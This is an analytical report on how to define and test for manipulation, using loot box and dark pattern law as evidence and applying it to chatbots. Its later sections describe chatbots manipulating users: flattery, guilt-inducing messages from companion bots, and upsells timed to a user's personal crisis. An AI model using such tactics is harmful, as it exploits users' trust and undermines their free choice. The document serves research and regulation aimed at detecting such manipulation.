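# Defining and measuring manipulation in chatbots: evidence from loot box and dark pattern regulation

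## Loot boxes, dark patterns and what it takes to measure manipulation

Manipulation influences what people believe, feel or do by means other than good reasons or force. People often complain that digital products are manipulative, but it is hard to tell whether a particular product is, because honest and manipulative sellers use many of the same methods. Regulators have faced this problem on a large scale with loot boxes in video games and dark patterns in websites and apps. They now face it again with chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write replies). A chatbot can flatter, reassure, warn or plead, and anyone who wants to prohibit manipulative uses of these abilities must first say how to recognise them.

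### A card pack and a subscription

A loot box is an in-game purchase with random contents that the buyer sees only after opening it. Players call the items a game gives as rewards "loot", and the box can also be a crate, a chest or a pack of cards. In *Loot box State of Play 2023*, Leon Xiao (2023) counts any randomised purchase as a paid loot box if players buy it with real money or with a premium in-game currency that costs real money.

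The football game FIFA 22, published by Electronic Arts (EA) with an age rating of 3, shows how such a purchase works. In its Ultimate Team mode, players build a side from cards of real footballers, which come in packs. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Insert Coin* (2022) estimates the cost of getting a special Kylian Mbappé card that was available for less than two weeks. The pack with the best odds cost about EUR 20 and had a 1.3% chance of containing any of eleven "Team of the Year" cards. If all eleven were equally likely, a buyer would need 847 packs on average to get Mbappé, at a cost of roughly EUR 13,500. But each buyer was limited to twelve of these packs in 24 hours. Buying the maximum every day for two weeks would yield 168 packs and, on the same assumption, about an 18% chance of getting the card. The Council thought even this estimate too generous, because the packs seemed to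 favour cheaper players.

Mainland China was the first to require sellers to publish loot box odds, in May 2017. Elsewhere, the early debate was about gambling law. EA announced in 2019 that it would stop selling its in-game currency in Belgium, and in the Netherlands one court upheld a fine against the company before a higher court overturned it (VGC, *18 European countries’ consumer groups have joined the fight against loot boxes*, 2022). Europe has since focused more on children. In October 2026 PEGI, the European age-rating body, began to raise the ratings of games with loot boxes to 16, including EA Sports FC, the successor to the FIFA series (VGC, *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16*, 2026). A month later the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18. The European Parliament and the member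 states still have to agree on a final text (Petrov, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, 2026).

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Some authors, including the Norwegian Consumer Council, prefer the term "deceptive design". In the best-known case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people without their consent in Prime, a paid subscription that renews automatically, and of knowingly making it hard to cancel. Fortune (2025) reported that some checkout buttons completed a purchase without making clear that they also started a subscription, and that customers who wanted to cancel had to go through a series of pages and options that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic.

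Consumer groups had described these practices more than four years before the case ended, according to EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025). The FTC sued in June 2023, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million consumers. Amazon admitted no guilt and maintains that joining and leaving are both simple, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). The settlement bars Amazon from using a decline button that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping" and requires it to let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up.

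An assessor cannot tell from either definition where the manipulation lies. Someone who buys a card pack knows that the contents are random, so randomness alone does not show manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) takes an influential definition of dark patterns from the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz. It covers designers who knowingly confuse users, obstruct the expression of their preferences, or "manipulate" them into certain actions. Because it includes the word "manipulate", it is circular as a definition of manipulation.

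### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which applies incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect the person to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics that fall between the two, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). It is hard to cover all ten with a definition based on a single feature.

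Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of how the influence works and could not easily become aware of it. Persuasion, by contrast, happens in the open, where a person can inspect it and push back. The definition fits misdirection, gaslighting and the exploitation of cognitive biases, but it fits badly with nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to overlook. Defenders of the account can reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip still makes the decision. On this view, irresistible pressure is coercion, and someone who gives in to resistible pressure has merely acted on a poor reason. That reply is coherent but would be awkward for a regulator, because only part of the Prime case would count as manipulation. A button that conceals a subscription is hidden influence, but a cancellation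 route of many pages is not, since anyone who has to click through it will notice.

Another group of views defines manipulation by how it affects reasoning. If manipulation must literally "bypass" reason, the definition covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but none of the ten tactics. If bypassing reason means any non-rational influence, the definition covers graphic warnings about smoking, appeals to the Golden Rule and dressing up for a job interview. More recent versions say that manipulation subverts reason rather than bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, for instance, holds that manipulators use a person's reasoning against that person's own effort to respond to reasons. On this view, a persuader helps someone respond to reasons, while a manipulator hinders them. It remains unclear whether the relevant reasons are the ones a person actually has, the ones they believe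 they have, or those of self-interest or morality.

On the trickery view, manipulation is similar to deception but broader. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when too much of it goes to something of little relevance to the choice. A persuader, by contrast, offers reasons that are good, or that at least seem good to the persuader. There is a dispute over which of these standards should apply. If the influencer's own standards decide, a salesman who sincerely believes a false claim does not manipulate, and a tester needs evidence about the salesman's mind. If objective standards decide, the tester needs to know whether the claim is true and which feelings suit the situation.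 For example, fireworks and triumphant music accompany the rarer cards in a FIFA pack, so the tester would have to judge how much excitement is appropriate to a chance of roughly one in 850.

Nagging and emotional blackmail need not involve any trick, so some philosophers explain them as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient remains unconvinced by the medical case but takes the drug anyway, to keep the relationship pleasant. Unlike persuasion, this pressure makes refusing harder without changing the patient's mind about the drug. This account best fits the Prime cancellation process, where cancelling took time and patience. Most proponents of the account claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so it cannot serve as a complete definition.

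One could define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, as Joel Rudinow more or less did in 1978. That covers far more cases but doesn't explain why two such different things share a name. Noggle recently proposed that both work by inducing mistakes, with trickery producing a faulty belief or feeling and pressure leading people to choose against their own better judgement. Felicia Ackerman and, at greater length, Shlomo Cohen do without a strict definition and argue that manipulation is a cluster of features, none of which is required in every case. Cohen adds that no clear boundary separates manipulation from innocent influence. If that is right, any yes-or-no test draws a line that the concept lacks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition will capture the everyday concept, but thinks that an approximate one can pick out the forms that deserve regulation.

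### Five questions for a definition

A regulator needs an operational definition, one that states which observations decide whether something counts as a case. "The shop sells items with random contents for real money" is operational because an assessor can open the shop and look. "The shop exploits players" becomes operational only once someone says what an assessor would see if it were true. The observations can concern a practice or its effect, so a definition has to settle whether a seller's manipulative trick counts as a case when the customer ignores it.

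If one trained assessor finds manipulation on a page and another finds ordinary salesmanship, the result depends on who assessed it. Researchers therefore report how well independent assessors agree, usually with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Assessors should agree well when they apply Xiao's definition of a paid loot box, and much less when they look for "unfair pressure to buy".

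Assessors can agree with each other, however, and still measure the wrong thing. Two assessors could agree perfectly about which shop pages are red, but that would not show which pages are manipulative. A definition of manipulation also needs validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A packet of Pokémon cards from a toy shop has random contents, just as a loot box does, and the Norwegian Consumer Council makes this comparison before listing the ways in which loot boxes are worse. A rule about randomness can identify products that involve chance, but someone still has to show whether those products are manipulative.

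Another consideration is whether an outsider can observe what the definition requires. EA published the 1.3% figure, but players couldn't check how the odds were divided among the eleven cards. In the Prime case, the FTC had internal documents in which Amazon employees described leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer". These documents emerged in the lead-up to a trial. Hardly anyone except an agency with the power to demand such material can use a definition that depends on it.

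A definition should also be hard to evade by redesign, because companies respond to rules. FIFA 21 introduced "Preview Packs", whose contents players could see before they paid. On a strict reading, a previewed pack is no longer a loot box, because its contents are known. But players had to buy the pack, or wait, to see what the next one held, and the Norwegian Consumer Council concluded that the preview only moved the uncertainty to the next purchase. Whatever EA's motive, a small change took the product outside the wording of the definition while keeping most of its attraction.

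Finally, the definition should not count ordinary persuasion as manipulation. The smoking warnings and the job interview are good test cases, and so is a friend's heartfelt plea to see a doctor. A definition that condemns these will either make honest sellers and advisers timid or, more probably, go unused. This requirement is in some tension with the previous one. Narrow wording leaves ordinary persuasion alone but is easy to design around, while broad wording is harder to evade but leaves more to each assessor's judgement, so assessors agree less.

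Regulators and researchers have used six kinds of test. A structural test checks whether a transaction has certain parts, such as payment, chance and a prize in gambling law. A disclosure test checks whether the seller gave buyers specified facts, such as the odds. A harm test checks for damage associated with use, such as overspending or dependence. A banned-design test compares an interface with written descriptions of forbidden designs. A distorted-choice test compares what people decided with what they would have decided without the practice. A purpose test requires evidence of what the designers were trying to achieve or what they built the system to maximise.

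### When the influence is a conversation

All six are easiest to imagine in a fixed design. An investigator can photograph the Prime checkout page and discuss its buttons with colleagues. A chatbot, however, composes each reply in response to what the user has just written. Shi and colleagues adapt the concept of dark patterns to this setting, defining them as manipulative or deceptive strategies of interaction, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer users toward beliefs, decisions or behaviours they might not otherwise adopt. Chatbots can do this through tone, emotional framing and social cues, whereas websites use layout and navigation. Small nudges can also add up over many turns, so a transcript may show a steady push in one direction even if no single message looks objectionable.

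The phrase about intention departs from the usual understanding of dark patterns as deliberate design. Shi and colleagues look at a behaviour's observable effect on users and leave the developer's intent open, because outsiders often cannot tell whether the behaviour was planned or emerged from training. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended influence counts as manipulation. Noggle discusses an algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. This process would tend to find a manipulative variant even though nobody chose it. One could say that manipulation does not require intention, that it does and so the algorithm does not manipulate, or that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's answer, which ties manipulation to a lack of concern for whether an influence reveals reasons to the person influenced, seems the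 most useful for testing. A system that selects for purchases alone necessarily lacks that concern.

Manipulation is also harder to distinguish from ordinary persuasion in conversation, because a chatbot, unlike a concealed button, makes arguments. It can steer users with accurate sentences by choosing which to say and how warmly. Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with one reply that contained a dark pattern and one neutral reply. Participants readily objected to simulated authority and intrusions on privacy, but they often missed flattery, politeness and verbosity, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some who did recognise a pattern liked it anyway, because they found it comforting or convenient. The sample is small, and participants judged prepared scenarios, not their own conversations. Still, the result suggests that asking users whether they noticed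 manipulation is a poor way to measure it, since on the hidden-influence account they would not report the cases where it succeeded.

Testers can therefore only estimate, from a sample of conversations, how strongly a chatbot tends to manipulate users. They have to choose the prompts, the kinds of user to simulate, the length of each conversation and how many times to repeat it, and they have to test again when the company replaces the model.

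## Testing for the elements of gambling

European authorities first tested loot boxes against gambling law. The usual test has three elements: a stake, an outcome that depends on chance, and a prize of value. If a product has all three, selling it without a licence is illegal, regardless of what the seller intended or whether any player was harmed. Authorities in different countries have applied this test to the card packs in EA's FIFA games and reached opposite conclusions. They disagree about what counts as a prize and how much of the game to consider.

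### One product, several verdicts

Belgium has the broadest reading. *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018), written for the country's Gaming Commission, examined Overwatch, FIFA 18, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive and Star Wars Battlefront II. Belgian law covers any game in which a bet of any kind can lead to a loss or win of any kind and chance plays at least a secondary part. Legislators chose that wording to end arguments about games of skill, which an earlier approach had covered only if chance was the main factor.

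Naessens counted a payment as a stake if players made it with real money or a currency they could buy, but not with coins they could only earn through play. In Counter-Strike, a crate cost about EUR 0.03 and the key to open it about EUR 2.10, so Naessens added the two together. The prize did not have to be worth money outside the game. A costume that only changes a character's appearance was enough, because players value it and developers encourage them to, for instance by colour-coding items by rarity. Naessens treated a worthless result, such as a duplicate footballer that the buyer could neither keep nor easily sell, as a lost bet.

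On this reading, the paid boxes in Overwatch, FIFA 18 and Counter-Strike were illegal gambling. Operators risked up to five years in prison and fines of up to EUR 800,000 for a first offence, and double that if the victim was a minor. Battlefront II no longer met the definition because it lacked a stake: after an outcry from players, EA had removed the option to pay for its crates shortly before the official release.

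The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, focused more on the prize. It objected to loot boxes when players could not influence the contents, the contents could be highly valuable and players could trade them. Four of the ten loot boxes in its 2018 study broke the law on this test, according to CMS's *Dutch court allows regulator to fine Electronic Arts for FIFA loot boxes*. In 2019 it ordered two EA companies to bring the FIFA packs into line with the law or pay up to EUR 5 million each. A court in The Hague upheld the order in 2020, reasoning that the packs were a game in their own right because players could open them without playing a match.

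The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, annulled the order on 9 March 2022. Bird & Bird's *FIFA 22 loot boxes no longer regarded as gambling in the Netherlands* explains that the court added a step before the test. Before asking about chance and value, an assessor must establish, from how most people play, that opening the box is a stand-alone game. Most FIFA players got their packs through play and opened them to strengthen a team for matches, which are a contest of skill. There was a black market, but it dealt mainly in whole accounts. The regulator could assess the buying and opening of packs on its own only if it showed that people did this separately from the game on a large scale, and it had not shown that. Nor had it argued that FIFA as a whole was a game of chance.

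In British law a prize must be money or "money's worth". The UK Gambling Commission takes this to include items that players can readily turn into cash, but not items that cannot leave the game. *Banning loot boxes for minors* (Spritzer, Fortim and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes boxes with a cash-out as the ones that need a licence in the UK. The trade body Video Games Europe attributes a similar position to Denmark and Sweden in its *Report by the Belgian Gaming Commission on loot boxes*. It has an obvious interest, but *Widespread Illegal Advertising of Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games in Belgium*, by independent researchers, also gives the lack of real-world monetary value as the reason most countries do not regulate loot boxes. A box can therefore become more likely to count as gambling, with no change to the box or its odds, if people unconnected to the seller set up a busy resale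 site.

Austrian courts disagreed for several years about whether FIFA's loot boxes, known as packs, were gambling. One court ordered Sony, which sells FIFA's in-game currency through its PlayStation shop, to refund EUR 338.26 because resale gave the cards in the packs a financial value (Lewis Silkin's *Out of the box thinking*). In 2023 a Viennese appeal court also treated the packs as unlawful gambling, and players began to file similar claims (DLA Piper's *Game Changer*). Vienna's Higher Regional Court then ruled the opposite way in two cases. The Supreme Court settled the question for FIFA in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court Shifts the Playing Field* (2026), the judges assessed the packs together with the rest of Ultimate Team and found that skill predominates there, since an experienced player with an average team can beat a novice with star players. They left open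 the possibility of a different ruling on other designs.

Austria's Supreme Court rejected two further claims in early 2026. The first, in January, came from a man who had spent EUR 5,521.93 on FIFA currency between 2014 and 2020 (Oberster Gerichtshof's *TE OGH 2026/1/28 4Ob82/25z* (2026)). The appeal court had reasoned that the buyer took no economic risk, because the terms of use ruled out selling the packs' contents. The Supreme Court agreed that the packs were not gambling but disagreed about which element was missing. When it rejected the second claim, for EUR 10,057.69, in March, it explained that once skill decides the game, there is no need to establish whether the buyer took an economic risk or whether virtual winnings are worth anything (Oberster Gerichtshof's *TE OGH 2026/3/10 1Ob9/26v* (2026)).

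### Four designs put through the test

The table applies these readings to four designs. The Belgian verdicts follow Naessens's findings on the four games, and the Dutch and Austrian verdicts on card packs come from the FIFA cases. The other verdicts apply each authority's stated reasoning and are not rulings.

| Design | Belgium since 2018 | Netherlands, 2018 to 2022 | Netherlands since 2022 | United Kingdom | Austria since December 2025 |
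|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon skins that players can sell for real money | Gambling | Gambling | Unsettled | Gambling | Unsettled |
| Football card packs whose contents players may not sell for real money | Gambling | Gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling |
| Cosmetic crates bought with a paid virtual currency, contents locked to the account | Gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling | Probably not gambling |
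| Random rewards earned through play, locked to the account | Not gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling | Not gambling |

Countries disagree most about the card packs. EA's terms forbid sales for real money, but players can trade cards for coins inside the game, and a black market exists outside it. The Dutch regulator counted both as trade. The Austrian Supreme Court disregarded the black market because it is outside the game that the contract describes.

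Only Belgium treats cosmetic crates as gambling. Their contents have no use in a match and no resale value, so they don't count as gambling under a test that requires economic value. Even under the stricter Dutch judgment of 2020, boxes with worthless contents were lawful, as were boxes that players had to earn, according to AKD's *Understanding the Dutch 'lootbox' judgment*.

Skins are hard to classify in the Netherlands and Austria because the FIFA rulings relied on what the cards are used for. A footballer from a pack can play in the next match, whereas a skin changes the look of a weapon. Where skins sell for real money, people have a reason to open crates without playing the game. However, the surrounding shooter is a game of skill, and a judge who insists on assessing the game as a whole might conclude on that basis that the crates are not gambling.

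### How the Belgian ban held up

Belgium took the strictest position, so it offers the best evidence on whether a broad structural definition changes what companies sell. In response, Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes there, according to MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*. Xiao checked how widely companies complied in a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the hypotheses and methods before the researcher collects any data.

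Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium for paid loot boxes. If the ban worked, there should have been none. Xiao planned to treat up to two positive cases as measurement error, and the reviews that Karhulahti (2022) published with *Has the "ban" of loot boxes eliminated them from Belgian mobile games?* discuss this margin at length. Xiao also planned to compare the Belgian share with a benchmark of 65% for countries without a ban. Earlier studies had found shares of 59% and later 77% in the UK, 62% in Australia and 91% in China.

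The overall result was 82%, and the share among games designed for minors ranged from 54.2% to 80.2%. As Karhulahti (2022) summarises in *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*, the overall figure was significantly above the benchmark, the opposite of what Xiao had predicted.

A list of top earners favours games that kept selling loot boxes, so this result doesn't show that the ban increased their number. When a company removes its loot boxes or leaves the country, its games tend to earn less and drop down the ranking, and others move up. The comparison with other countries is also inexact because some of the 100 games simulated casino play, which the Gaming Commission confirmed it regards as gambling but earlier researchers had not counted. An additional analysis excluded these 15 games, leaving 85. Even if all 15 were among the 82 games counted as having loot boxes,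 reclassifying them would leave 67, when the law implied there should be none.

The reviews also cast doubt on how easily assessors can recognise a paid loot box. Two earlier studies had disagreed in 22.9% of cases. In the game Wild Rift, Xiao found that players could not buy the energy needed to open a box, but could buy a season pass that gave access to it. Karhulahti thought players had to keep playing to earn the pass's rewards, and wondered whether a box obtained this way was really for sale. Even with a structural definition, assessors can disagree if a company puts enough steps between payment and prize.

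Players could get round the blocks that companies had placed on loot boxes in Belgium. Xiao opened several British loot boxes while in Belgium. One game apparently detected a player's location from their internet address, so a VPN (a service that makes a device appear to be elsewhere) was enough to get round its block. At Brussels airport, the block failed even without a VPN. A reviewer fairly objected that this doesn't show whether players actually get round the blocks. Spritzer and colleagues cite separate research in which Belgian adolescents reached loot boxes through alternative accounts, VPNs and unofficial sellers.

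Karhulahti objected to calling Belgium's loot box ban "ineffective" because an unenforced rule can still change behaviour over time, and a single count of top games cannot measure that change. Finland, for example, has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining anyone, and helmet use has risen from 35% to 60%. The point is reasonable, but Belgium had threatened prison sentences, and four years later most of the best-selling mobile games there still contained loot boxes.

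Press coverage in August 2022 brought about changes that the threat had not. The Belgian justice minister accepted the findings, and within weeks the makers of Empires & Puzzles and of Roblox, a platform on which users build and play games, had taken steps to comply, according to Xiao in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*. In September 2022 the Gaming Commission suggested that licensed loot boxes under set conditions might protect players better than a ban that is difficult to enforce, and a report in December 2024 went further, calling a ban undesirable. In January 2025, however, the Enterprise Court of Antwerp held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes are illegal in Belgium. A related referral to the EU's Court of Justice might have produced a ruling for the whole Union, but the parties settled and the case lapsed (*Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised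 on social media*).

A company might leave a banned product in an app store through neglect, but it has to decide to advertise one. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, looked up 372 games with loot boxes in the public archive of advertisements that EU law requires Meta to keep. They used the Netherlands as a comparison, because a company that advertised there but not in Belgium had presumably left Belgium out on purpose. All but four of the 174 games advertised in the Netherlands had also been advertised in Belgium. They found 1,574 advertisements for games with loot boxes and for social casino games (apps that imitate slot machines or poker), with at least 4.5 million views in total. The settings on 72.5% of these advertisements allowed them to reach people under 21, who are barred from even licensed online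 gambling in Belgium, apart from the national lottery.

The study needed no complaint, access to company records or cooperation from the sellers. This is a strength of structural definitions, because once a legislator has fixed the elements, outsiders can count violations with few resources and embarrass those responsible. Belgium had such a definition but failed to enforce it.

### From gambling to age limits

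Brazil's Digital Child and Adolescent Act, passed in September 2025, prohibits loot boxes in games that are directed at minors or that minors are likely to use, whether or not the loot boxes count as gambling. The ban was due to take effect in March 2026, according to Wccftech's *Austrian Supreme Court Declares EA Sport FC's Loot Boxes and FC Ultimate Mode "Do Not Constitute Gambling"*. The Act covers features in which a player pays for random virtual items or advantages without knowing what they are or whether they will be useful. It also covers currencies bought with real money, but exempts free random rewards. Companies face fines of up to 10% of revenue, and the authorities can suspend a service.

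Spritzer and colleagues present Brazil's law as a public health law, founded on the psychological mechanisms that make gambling harmful. But its definition is still structural. An assessor looks for payment, randomness and unknown content, and doesn't have to show that any of those mechanisms is affecting anyone. The main change is that the prize no longer needs to have any value. The law would prohibit the first three designs in the table for minors but not the fourth, which is also where Belgium draws the line. Brazil reaches the same result without arguments about resale or the role of skill, and the difficult question becomes whether minors are likely to play.

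There is little public evidence yet on compliance. Before the ban took effect, Spritzer and colleagues expected large publishers to comply more readily than the many small developers of mobile games. They also expected companies to replace loot boxes with other ways of earning money, such as battle passes, which sell a fixed set of rewards that players unlock by playing. A battle pass involves no chance, so it falls outside the definition, however much it pressures players to keep playing.

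In a judgment reported in June 2026, a Brazilian court ordered Activision Blizzard to pay about $3.5 million for selling loot boxes to minors in Hearthstone, Overwatch and Call of Duty, according to GameZone's *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026). The judgment was not a result of the new law, because the children's rights organisation ANCED had brought the case in 2021, four years before the Act. It came from a civil suit, not a gambling regulator or a criminal prosecution. ANCED argued that loot boxes are disguised gambling aimed at children, citing their coloured lights and limited-time events as well as chance. The court also ruled against Microsoft, Apple, Tencent and Riot Games. It ordered the companies to verify ages, show odds on the purchase screen and refund guardians whose children had bought boxes without permission. The companies can still appeal.

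The EU may follow a similar path. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a resolution asking the Commission to address loot boxes in its planned Digital Fairness Act (Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*). Petrov reports that the Commission's proposal, presented a year later, groups loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs as "paid-for variable reward systems". Sellers could not offer them in games directed at minors, or to players they know with reasonable certainty are under 18. Adults could still buy them, with the odds displayed and a switch to turn the whole system off.

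Here too the argument is now about the age of the audience. The draft treats age ratings as evidence of who a game is for, and industry groups read the draft as covering every game rated below 18. Petrov points out that PEGI's new minimum rating of 16 for games with loot boxes could itself place a game among those that may not sell them. A publisher that wanted to keep its card packs would need an 18 rating, and would still have to refuse buyers it knew to be younger.

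### What a structural verdict leaves out

The gambling test does well on several requirements for a workable definition. Outsiders can apply it without evidence of a designer's intentions or a buyer's state of mind. It also excludes ordinary persuasion, such as a heartfelt plea, which involves no stake and no random draw. Its weakness is its validity as a measure of manipulation, as the Belgian report shows.

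Before turning to the law, Naessens lists techniques that lure players into buying, including boxes available only for a short time, private currencies that obscure prices, and a system patented by the publisher Activision that matches a player against a stronger opponent who already owns an item the player might want. None of these techniques is an element of the offence, though most people looking for manipulation would start with them. Some help Naessens show that players value the prizes, but a seller could abandon them all and still be running an illegal game of chance. Battlefront II still opened its free crates with an animation like that of a slot machine, but it no longer counted as an illegal game of chance once the payment option was removed.

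Requiring an element of chance can even exclude some of the more manipulative loot boxes. Naessens worried that a company might use data on a player's spending and habits to decide what a box contains. Withholding the wanted item from the people most likely to keep paying would be far more manipulative than a fair draw. It would also be less random, so the seller could argue that the box was not a game of chance at all. Naessens avoided this problem by judging chance from the position of the player, who cannot predict the result in either case. The report found no proof that any of the four games used data in this way, though the makers of Overwatch and Battlefront II did not answer questions about how their boxes worked. In the Austrian case of January 2026, the courts found that FIFA's algorithm took no account of a player's existing team or of whether the player had paid with real money.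 That finding is highly relevant to how fairly EA treated its customers, but the courts based their verdict on the skill involved in the matches.

### Structural checks on a chatbot

A structural test of a chatbot would examine the features of the product around the conversation. Besides paid random rewards, these could include engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and notifications that the user did not trigger, both of which adults could switch off under the Digital Fairness Act proposal.

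An assessor could check all three with test accounts. For random rewards, the assessor would buy whatever a companion chatbot sells, such as outfits or gift boxes for the character, and record whether the contents were known before payment. For streaks, the assessor would use the app daily, skip a day and note whether anything was lost. For unprompted messages, the assessor would only need to leave an account idle for two weeks and count the messages that arrive. Two assessors should nearly always get the same results, and they could repeat the tests after every update. Companies may treat users differently, so the accounts would have to vary in age, spending and frequency of use.

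The definitions would need more care than they do in games. Chatbots usually generate text and images with some randomness, so a person who pays for ten AI-generated pictures receives virtual items whose exact content nobody knows in advance. Read literally, Brazil's definition of a loot box might cover that purchase. A sensible rule would have to distinguish chance that the seller adds to create suspense from chance that comes with the technology, perhaps based on whether the seller sorts the results by rarity. A rule on unprompted messages would need an exception for reminders users have requested, such as a daily prompt to take medicine. The Dutch dispute about FIFA could also recur if, for example, the maker of a language tutor argued that a streak is part of a course and should not be judged on its own.

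Even with good definitions, these checks would miss most of what makes a chatbot's influence distinctive. A company that removes its streak counter can still offer a companion that writes, after a day's silence, that it had been waiting and was starting to worry. That message may bring the user back more reliably than a streak counter, but it has no structural feature for the checks to detect. Assessors can count some events inside a conversation, such as how often the chatbot offers a paid upgrade just after a user has described a personal crisis, or asks another question once the user has said goodbye. But they would have to read the messages to tell whether a question after a goodbye is a courtesy or an attempt to make the user feel guilty for leaving.

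## Testing for disclosure

Several governments allow companies to sell loot boxes but require them to tell players what they are buying. The idea is that influence is fair if the buyer knows the relevant facts: that the contents are random, how likely each reward is, and what the box costs in real money. A player who knows all this can judge whether the box is worth the price, and may still buy it for fun. The approach fits the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because disclosure reveals the facts. It also suits game companies, which can keep selling the same boxes.

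### What companies must show, and where

China's rules require companies to publish the odds of loot box rewards. But companies can do so either on the page where players buy the box or on the game's official website, as Xiao, Henderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gaming the system*. The rules don't specify the size or wording of the notice, or how to present the numbers. In effect, companies must also disclose "pity timers", which change the odds as a player buys more boxes. In Arknights, for example, a player who gets nothing rare in nine boxes is guaranteed a rare reward in the tenth.

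South Korea relied on an industry code until March 2024, when an amendment to its Game Industry Promotion Act began requiring companies to disclose loot box odds in the game, on its website and in advertisements. Taiwan requires a warning as well as the odds, but *Warning! Poor Compliance with Loot Box Probability Disclosure and Warning Regulations* (Huang, Xiao and Xiong, 2026) reports that companies comply poorly.

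App stores have their own rules. Since December 2017, Apple has required all iPhone games to let players see the odds for each type of item before they buy, but it does not say where the odds must appear. Google introduced a similar rule for its Play store in 2019, which also requires the odds to appear close to the purchase.

Age-rating labels disclose only that a game sells random items. In mid-2020, PEGI and its North American counterpart, ESRB, announced a label reading "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) reports that the International Age Rating Coalition, whose ratings appear in app stores, also adopted it. Parents can read the label on a game's store page before downloading the game, but 71% of popular games with loot boxes on Google Play did not carry the label.

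The UK government decided to let the industry try regulating itself before considering legislation. The trade body Ukie published eleven principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to apply them. Principle 4 requires companies to disclose that a game contains loot boxes before anyone buys or downloads it. Principle 5 requires them to give the odds for every loot box where players can easily find them, which can be on a website if the game points players to it. Principle 1 goes beyond disclosure and provides that under-18s should not be able to buy a loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge.

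### Published somewhere or seen before buying

Xiao, Henderson and their colleagues checked whether 100 of the highest-grossing iPhone games in China in June 2020 followed the Chinese disclosure rules. They played each game for up to 40 minutes. If they found no loot box, they spent up to two hours looking for one in players' videos and screenshots. They then looked for odds in the game and on its website, and recorded the steps needed to reach them. Two researchers independently coded 15 of the games and agreed on at least 93% of verdicts for every question, with kappas between 0.87 and 1.

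Of the 91 games with loot boxes, 87 published odds for at least one box, but 35 of those 87 published them only on a website. Most website notices were in a list of news posts, where newer posts would push them down. Five were on pages that no other page on the website linked to. In one game, players had to open customer support and ask a bot about "probabilities" in English, because the Chinese word did not work. Only five games showed the odds automatically on the purchase page.

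Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK in January 2024 and again in July, when the Ukie principles took effect. A researcher played each game for an hour, giving an age of 17 whenever the game asked, and checked whether it disclosed the odds for each loot box found. Disclosure in any format counted, however obscure, but a game passed only if all its boxes had odds. Xiao and Lund decided in advance that a pass rate below 80% would be inadequate. They also invited the government and Ukie to say beforehand how each would interpret different results, but report that both declined.

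Of the 81 games with loot boxes in the July sample, 51 gave odds for at least one box and seven gave them for every box found. Nineteen mentioned loot boxes on their store page, up from eight of 83 in January, but always in text that users had to tap "more" to read. None asked for a parent's consent before selling a loot box, although ten refused to let a self-declared 17-year-old play.

The table shows the share of games with loot boxes that pass under different definitions of disclosure.

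| What counts as disclosure | China, 2020 (91 games) | UK, July 2024 (81 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds for at least one loot box, in the game or on its website | 95.6% | No figure |
| Odds for at least one loot box, in the game | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| The same, shown automatically or behind a button that refers to odds | 12.1% | 12.3% |
| The same, shown automatically on the purchase page | 5.5% | 2.5% |
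| Odds for every loot box found | No figure | 8.6% |

About 96% of the Chinese games disclosed the odds for at least one loot box somewhere a determined reader could find them, but only about 5% disclosed them prominently. A regulator could truthfully report either figure as the disclosure rate. The lower one comes much closer to measuring whether an ordinary player would see the odds before paying, which is what matters if disclosure is supposed to make the sale fair. The British figure for prominent disclosure is almost the same, even though China had a binding law and Britain a voluntary code. The methods differed somewhat, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a legal duty to disclose does little to make the odds prominent if sellers can choose where to put them.

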